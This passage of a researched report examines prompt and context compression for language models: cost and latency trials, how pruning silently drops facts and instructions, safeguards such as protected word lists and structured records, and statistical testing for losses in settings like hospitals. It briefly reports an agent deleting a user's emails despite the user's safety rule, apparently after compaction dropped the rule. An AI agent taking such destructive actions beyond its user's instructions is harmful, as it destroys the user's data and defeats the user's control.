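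The model's shorter answers should worry a company more than reassure it. The trial truncated the instructions, so the model may have written less because part of the task was missing. Only 13% of the answers at that setting met the trial's own standard for similarity to the originals. The sample was also incomplete, since 841 of the 1,199 runs failed, mostly because the account ran out of credit.

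Whether compression saves time also depends on the length of the prompt and the software running the model. Kummer and colleagues ran more than 30,000 tests with prompts of up to 50,000 tokens, several kinds of hardware, and both open and commercial models. On a powerful processor, LLMLingua took up to 21 seconds to compress a 48,000-token prompt, and LLMLingua-2 took at most about three. With basic software for running the model, the first token of the answer arrived three to four times sooner when prompts longer than 2,000 tokens were compressed fivefold. With software optimised for speed, most of that advantage disappeared, and compressing shorter prompts caused a delay. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, accessed through OpenAI's commercial service, showed no reliable gain, and long prompts sometimes took more than twice as long.

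Pruning does not always save money with agents, because they can go back for what is missing. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026), written by employees of a company that sells a token-saving product, compared the actual bills for coding tasks. The most aggressive setup removed 38.4% of the tokens in the agent's tool output, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Tool output made up only about 3% of the original cost, and agents that lacked a detail could take extra turns to find it, resending the whole context each time.

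Satish and colleagues tested context compression in nearly 35,000 runs with three open-weight models. On one set of programming tasks, clearing old tool results let a Qwen model solve about as many problems for 29% less money. But on a set of command-line tasks, 11 of the 12 compression policies they tried with the same model lowered its success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points, and all of them made it slower.

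GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* reports that in live trials, removing line numbers from files, compressing repetitive tool output, and shortening one set of instructions each cut costs by 2.9% to 5.5%. Cahoon and colleagues estimated much larger savings for TRACE, but they used list prices rather than actual bills.

### What the trials could detect

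These trials monitored cost, speed and average quality. The table lists each trial's measures and a reason they could miss a lost fact or instruction.

| Trial | What it measured | How a loss could go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Defra | Similarity in the wording of answers | A reversed warning can share nearly all its words with the original |
| *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* | Cost and similarity of answers | No one checked whether the answers were correct |
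| Kummer and colleagues | Time, memory and benchmark scores | A fact counts only if a benchmark question depends on it |
| Satish and colleagues | Task success, tokens, time and cost | Every method left the task instructions untouched |
| Weinberger and Hozez | Bills and success on coding tasks | An agent can finish a task while breaking a rule that the test does not cover |
| GitHub | Cost, quality measures and attempts to recover deleted text | An agent looks for missing text only if it has a reason to suspect a gap |

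Defra states that it did not measure factual accuracy or whether the model completed its task, and it advises teams to prove output quality before they use compression in a real service.

A loss becomes visible when the task depends on the deleted detail. Kummer and colleagues used LLMLingua-2 to cut prompts averaging 10,300 tokens to 3,000. When models then had to identify a numbered paragraph, accuracy sometimes fell below 50% because the compressor had removed the numbering. The quality of summaries stayed about the same, so a team that used its model only for summaries would not have noticed the problem.

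They also found that LLMLingua often missed its target length. For prompts longer than 8,000 tokens, the average error in the retention ratio exceeded 0.15, so a user who asked for half the text might get 35% or 65% of it. LLMLingua-2 stayed close to its target.

Weinberger and Hozez describe a loss that produced wrong answers with no error message. Their compressor replaced long lists of search results with a ranked selection. Sometimes the agent passed the results directly to another program to count them, and that program returned a normal-looking count of the lines in the shortened version. The researchers found the fault and changed the software to leave results uncompressed when another program would read them.

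GitHub found a lost instruction only after the change had reached users. A model had cut the guidance for launching several agents at once by about half. In doing so, it turned a caution about running agents in parallel into a rigid rule, which forced independent agents to work one after another. GitHub's initial tests had not covered this behaviour. Its engineers stopped the live experiment, wrote a test for the behaviour, and replaced the rule with a sentence. They warn that if nobody tests a behaviour, "a shorter prompt can remove it without anyone noticing". Users could notice this loss because their agents slowed down, but losing a ban on opening a confidential file would cause no slowdown to alert them.

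In *Local-Splitter*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) had a small model shorten prompts, which saved 19% to 22% of tokens in three of four kinds of work, based on ten artificial samples of each. They decided in advance which losses mattered by telling the model to preserve file paths, variable names, error messages and numbers exactly. That list covers what a programmer would notice missing first, but it does not include prohibitions.

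### Incident reports and harm to patients

None of these trials or incident records concerns a patient, and the medical experiments on pruning did not track patient outcomes. Even if a thorough search found no reported injuries, that would be weak evidence that pruning is safe, given how injuries come to be reported.

Yue's case was more likely than most to be noticed and well documented. She watched the deletions happen, knew what compaction was, and worked in AI safety at a famous company. Her post drew close to ten million views, according to Ahmed. Yet the case's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, dates from 18 June, nearly four months after the event (*Incident 1542*, 2026). The entry lists a single news report and attributes the explanation about compaction to Yue.

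The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs another collection, a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from the news. Its entry on the case, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), describes the agent as "ignoring a critical safety rule set by the user". If compaction had removed the rule, that description is wrong, because the agent could not ignore a rule it no longer had. Someone counting cases of lost instructions could easily miss an entry worded like this, and cases that never reach the news will not enter the monitor.

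A deleted allergy would be much harder to trace. If a patient reacts badly to a drug, staff first have to recognise that a prescribing error caused the reaction, not the illness. They then have to connect the prescription to a summary that a model wrote, perhaps days earlier. The full record still contains the allergy, so the obvious conclusion is that the doctor overlooked it or the model made a mistake. An investigator would need the shortened text that the model received to identify pruning as the cause.

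The chance of tracing an error to pruning is the product of the chances at each step, so it can be small even when no single step is very unlikely. As an invented example, suppose staff recognise one in four such errors, connect one in ten of those with the model's summary, and examine the pruned text in one in ten of the remaining cases. They would then trace one error in 400 to its cause, and it would enter the public record only if someone published it.

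After the Meta incident, Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, called for end-to-end audits to establish what went wrong and who is responsible. Auditing a pruning failure this way requires records that someone decided to keep before it happened. A hospital that stores the patient's chart and the model's answer, but not the shortened prompt, can see that the answer omitted an allergy in the chart but cannot tell whether the model received that information.

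## Methods that protect critical content, and how well they are tested

A stored copy of the pruned prompt lets an investigator explain a loss afterwards. Developers have also proposed ways to prevent losses, such as exempting certain words from deletion or keeping critical items separate. Most of these methods need someone to decide what is critical before knowing what the model will be asked. Hardly any developers have measured how many critical facts their safeguards preserve.

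### Words that a compressor may not delete

The LLMLingua software includes several protections, but a developer has to turn them on. Microsoft's *LLMLingua Series Documentation* describes a list of words or characters that LLMLingua-2 must keep, and a switch that makes it keep every token containing a digit. By default the list is empty and the switch is off. The documentation's example lists only the line break and the question mark.

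A developer can also put tags around a passage to exempt it from compression. The documentation gives an example from a council meeting transcript, where tags protect the speaker labels. In the untagged text, compression reduces the amount in a $200 spending proposal to "0" and removes sums of $10,000 and $500.

The tags and the word list don't seem to work together. In an adapted copy of the code that carries Microsoft's copyright notice, the program passes the word list to LLMLingua-2 but not which passages are tagged, so LLMLingua-2 would prune a tagged warning like any other text. The older LLMLingua applies the tags but not the list. This part of the code doesn't alert the user in either case.

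The list accepts at most 100 entries by default, far fewer than the drugs a hospital stocks. If a word takes several tokens, the code matches only its exact spelling, so an entry for "warfarin" would not cover "Warfarin" at the start of a line.

Chokshi's pipeline protects names as well as negations. It identifies the names with a program that recognises people, places and organisations, categories that do not include drugs or doses. Chokshi never ran the pipeline with either protection switched off, so the results do not show how much the protections help.

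Some indirect evidence suggests that negations and names are worth protecting. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down*, started with 42 small programs based on linguistic rules. Some of these kept negations, quantifiers such as "all", and words such as "must" and "may", whatever the length limit. Language models repeatedly edited and combined the programs, and the search kept the versions that led to the most correct answers.

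The best programs at retention ratios of about 0.67, 0.4 and 0.25 all protected negations and named entities. At about 0.17, the best program preserved only the most important entities and dropped finer detail. A search that rewards average accuracy may therefore give up some protections when prompts are cut the most. The rules also did not guarantee good results, since on short reading passages the programs scored below all eight rival methods at the three lowest ratios. Ma and colleagues do not report the effect of removing only the negation rule from a finished program.

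A compressor can keep a protected word but delete the words it depends on for its meaning. *Telegraph English* (2026) points out that token deletion can separate a number from its unit, or leave a pronoun without the noun it refers to. In an invented example, a compressor that protects drug names and digits could cut "insulin, 10 units in the morning and 6 at night" to "insulin 10 6". Protecting "units" as well would still not show which dose is for the morning and which is for the night.

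Whoever writes a list of critical words also has to foresee which words will matter. A patient's passing remark about keeping pigeons can matter to a doctor investigating an unexplained cough, because exposure to pigeons can cause a lung disease. No sensible list would include "pigeons", and a list long enough to include every such word would leave little to delete.

### Fewer tokens for the same text

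A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, often breaks medical terms into pieces. One common tokeniser splits "Spirometry", a breathing test, into three. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Token to Token Pair*, shorten records by giving such terms tokens of their own, without deleting any words. Their method, MedTPE, has three steps:

1. A program finds tokens that often occur next to each other in medical records and merges them into new tokens. It favours combinations that are common and replace many old tokens.
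2. About 5,000 new tokens take the place of the rarest ones in the model's vocabulary, so the vocabulary stays the same size. The tokeniser can still write any text that used the old tokens by spelling it out in smaller pieces.
3. Each new token starts with the average of its parts' vectors. The researchers then train only these vectors, until the model's output resembles what the original model wrote for the same records.

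In tests on four prediction tasks using hospital records, MedTPE reduced the number of tokens by 23% to 32% and the running time by 34% to 63%. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. LLMLingua-2 removed the same share of tokens as MedTPE.

| Prediction | Original | MedTPE | LLMLingua-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.103 |
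| Which of 25 conditions the patient has | 0.201 | 0.218 | 0.020 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.205 | 0.209 | 0.176 |
| Pancreatic cancer within a year | 0.047 | 0.066 | 0.044 |

MedTPE did at least as well as the original on every task, but the model was so poor at these predictions that the scores are weak evidence of whether it noticed any particular fact. Llama3-1B improved more, with its score for predicting deaths rising from 0.033 to 0.109. Much of that gain may come from its answers following the required format 89% of the time instead of 33%. On school science questions, accuracy fell by about three points for Qwen and five for Llama.

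Zhu and colleagues call the method lossless because a program can turn the tokens back into the exact original text, but that does not guarantee that a model can interpret them. When the researchers skipped the third step, Qwen's score on deaths fell to 0.031 and Llama's to zero, although the tokens still encoded every word of the records.

MedTPE has the advantage that nobody has to decide which content is critical. Even a remark about pigeons, for example, stays in the record in case a later question needs it. But the savings levelled off at about 30%, and the method requires changes to the model's tokeniser and internal vectors. A hospital could use it with an open-weight model on its own computers, but not with a commercial service that doesn't allow these changes.

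Choi and colleagues replace repeated phrases in a document with short codes, a step that is reversible and needs no access to the model. They also offer optional rounding of numbers, which is not reversible. The user sets a limit on the rounding error and so has to know in advance how small a difference could matter.

### Keeping critical items apart

Another approach divides a conversation into separate facts, decisions and rules before shortening it. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* describes a framework that records each item's subject and value, how binding it is, and what it applies to. Each record has a link to the source passage, a confidence score and a rating for how much its loss would matter. "No external libraries" and "don't use libs" become the same record, so a program can detect a later record that contradicts it.

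The framework writes these records in a compact notation called Context Compression Language (CCL), which also has a minimal form for less important items. The system also keeps the source passage for anything it flags as relevant to safety.

The paper's evidence comes from three programming prompts and two conversations, each with 12 to 15 critical items. CCL preserved every item while shortening the text by 22%, and the minimal form preserved 94% while shortening it by 42%. A short prose summary preserved only 61%. A carefully structured prose summary also preserved every item and was slightly shorter than CCL, which suggests that deciding what to keep matters more than the notation. The researchers listed the critical items and wrote all the shortened versions themselves, so, as they acknowledge, the perfect scores are not independent evidence of reliability.

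In *SemanticZip*, Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026) propose dividing a prompt into a protected part and a part written in shorthand. The protected part contains exact numbers, negations, refusals, and medical and legal facts. In their travel-plan example, they protect a severe peanut allergy and shorten four days in Lisbon to "LIS/4d". They recommend protecting anything ambiguous, since protecting something unnecessarily only takes up extra space.

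The evidence for SemanticZip also comes from five cases that its authors wrote, none of them medical. This time, a separate model that had not seen the originals reconstructed the items from each shortened version.

| Format | Tokens saved | Critical items recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Structured prose | 19.1% | 96.1% |
| CCL | 8.7% | 95.5% |
| Minimal CCL | 39.4% | 87.8% |
| SemanticZip shorthand | 46.5% | 79.4% |
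| SemanticZip with emoji | 34.7% | 68.4% |

The shorthand lost about a fifth of the critical items. The model rarely invented replacements, so most errors were omissions. Trukhina and Vashkelis conclude that the shorthand is unsuitable for safety-critical content. As a safeguard, they recommend combining a protected part with shorthand, but they tested each format only separately.

Their scoring could also miss dangerous errors. A reconstructed item can score up to 0.40 for the subject, 0.20 for the relation, 0.30 for the value and 0.10 for the type, and it counts as recovered at 0.72. An item with a completely wrong value but everything else right scores 0.70, just below the threshold. If the program gives even slight credit for similar values, "50 mg" would count as a recovery of "5 mg". At 0.65, one of the alternative thresholds they suggest trying, even "allowed" in place of "forbidden"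 would pass.

Both frameworks depend on a person or program first recognising the critical items. According to the first paper, no notation can preserve an item that the extraction step has missed. Its definition of a critical item depends on the current question, so the mention of pigeons would probably be put in the shorthand, if it were kept at all. Wang and colleagues' instruction extractor and Chen's constraint pinning have more evidence behind them, but they protect explicit rules, not facts. Leaving the system instructions uncompressed, as Defra did, needs no extractor but protects only the text in those instructions.

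### Going back to the original

A system that keeps the full text can restore content it wrongly cut from a prompt. Storage costs are a poor reason to discard that text. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) compared lossless file compression of news articles with a method that deletes some of the text and has a model reconstruct it. File compression reduced the articles to 51% of their original size. Mild deletion, which left 80% to 90% of the characters, reduced them to between 43% and 50%, but the reconstructions preserved only 89% to 95% of the named entities. A hospital that stored its records this way would save little space and could lose up to 11% of the names in them.

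The difficulty is knowing when to go back. The CCL framework calculates a confidence score for each item from five checks:

confidence = 0.30 × source + 0.25 × agreement + 0.20 × recovery + 0.15 × format + 0.10 × anchor

The score combines five checks: whether an exact source passage supports the item, whether independent extractors agree, whether a decoder can recover the item, whether the record has a valid format, and whether the source contains an obvious sign such as a number, a negation or a name. For the invented instruction "stop the tablets until the kidney results are back", the score is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.65 if the extractors disagree and there is no obvious sign, but the other three checks succeed. Because this is below 0.70, the system adds the source passage. If an important item scores below 0.50, the system keeps the whole original message. The paper presents the weights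 and thresholds as illustrations and reports no test of them.

An item the extractor missed has no score, so it can't trigger a return to the original prompt. Uncertainty is also a poor trigger for compressors that delete predictable words, because these compressors are most confident about routine words, such as the "no" after "Allergies:".

*Adaptive Focus Memory for Language Models* (Cruz, 2025) describes a method that keeps each earlier message in full, shortens it, or replaces it with a placeholder, depending on the message's relevance, age and importance. A system that repeats this choice at every turn could restore a message when a new question makes it relevant, so it can handle unexpected questions better than a fixed list. Cruz reports that the method preserves constraints reliably, but tested it on only two scenarios, a traveller with a severe peanut allergy and a user who wants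 help with tax evasion. Almost any importance rating would pick out a severe allergy. The method might still miss a mention of pigeons when a doctor asks about a cough, because the two subjects share no words. Keyword search did badly on patient records for a similar reason.

Going back to the full text also reduces the savings. If a system keeps a share r of the text but has to send the full version too in a share f of cases, the average input is r + f of the original length. With r at 0.2, the system saves tokens only if it goes back in fewer than 80% of cases. Going back in 30% would reduce the saving from 80% to 50%.

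### How to test for silent loss

A hospital or company can test its own compressor without waiting for better published evidence. Testers would first list the critical facts and standing instructions in a sample of real prompts, before anyone sees the pruned versions. Allergy lists and drug charts can supply many of the facts. To cover questions nobody has asked yet, testers could also pick sentences at random and ask a clinician whether the answer to any plausible question would depend on them.

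Testers need to check both whether each fact is still in the pruned text and whether the model's answer has changed, because a model can fill in a missing fact correctly by chance and some losses don't affect the answer. For a standing instruction, the test should include a request that the instruction forbids.

Answers can also change by chance, as they did in Chokshi's control even with the randomness setting at zero. Testers should therefore run the full prompt twice. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 cases, 14 answers go from right to wrong after pruning, but five also change this way when testers rerun the full prompt. Pruning probably accounts for about nine of the 14, and the pruned text will help show which ones.

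The CCL framework's list of error types is useful for counting losses. The invented examples below show errors that deletion alone can produce.

| Type of error | Original | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Allergic to penicillin. | (nothing) |
| Weakening | Call the surgeon immediately if the foot turns cold | Call surgeon if foot turns cold |
| Changed value | 12.5 mg | 125 mg |
| Reversal | Not for resuscitation | For resuscitation |
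| Wrong scope | No solid food before the scan | No solid food |
| Wrong time | Took lithium until 2019 | Took lithium |

A clinician should also grade each fact by the worst plausible result of losing it, before seeing the pruned text. Ten losses in 3,000 cases might all be meal preferences, or one might be a penicillin allergy. The report should list severe losses separately, because the overall loss rate doesn't show how serious each loss was.

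### How many cases are enough

The calculation for the 83 allergies in the medical tests works for any number of cases. If a test finds no losses in n independent cases, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 300 cases, that upper limit is about 1%.

A hospital that finds no losses in a test of 300 records could still lose a critical fact in up to about 1,000 of the 100,000 records it prunes each year. Any loss found in the test raises that limit.

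| Losses found | Upper limit with 300 cases | Upper limit with 3,000 cases | Cases needed to rule out 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% | about 6,300 |

These figures assume that the cases are independent. Losses tend to cluster within a record, so 3,000 facts from 100 records are not independent. A standard approximation divides the number of facts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of facts per record and ρ is the correlation between their losses. With 30 facts per record and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 facts are equivalent to about 770 independent ones, and a test that finds no losses is still consistent with a loss rate of up to about 0.4%. Testing one fact from each of 3,000 records across many departments gives much stronger evidence.

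If a model compares the texts and catches only 80% of losses, testers need about 3,750 cases instead of 3,000 to establish the same limit. They can estimate the model's catch rate by deliberately deleting some facts and counting how many deletions it finds. The limit applies only to the kind of fact tested, so finding 3,000 allergies intact reveals little about whether doses or instructions are preserved.

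Running the models costs little. At $8 per million input tokens, reading 3,000 records of 10,000 tokens each costs $240, plus the cost of the answers. Preparing the list of facts costs more, because at five minutes per record it takes a clinician 250 hours. A hospital would need to repeat the test after changing the compressor, the retention ratio or its note templates, though it could reuse much of the list.

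Staff can keep checking for losses once the system is in use. If they examine 100 randomly chosen prompts a day and the compressor loses a critical fact in one prompt in 1,000, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one loss within 30 days. A hospital that prunes 2,000 prompts a day would lose critical facts from about 60 prompts in that time.
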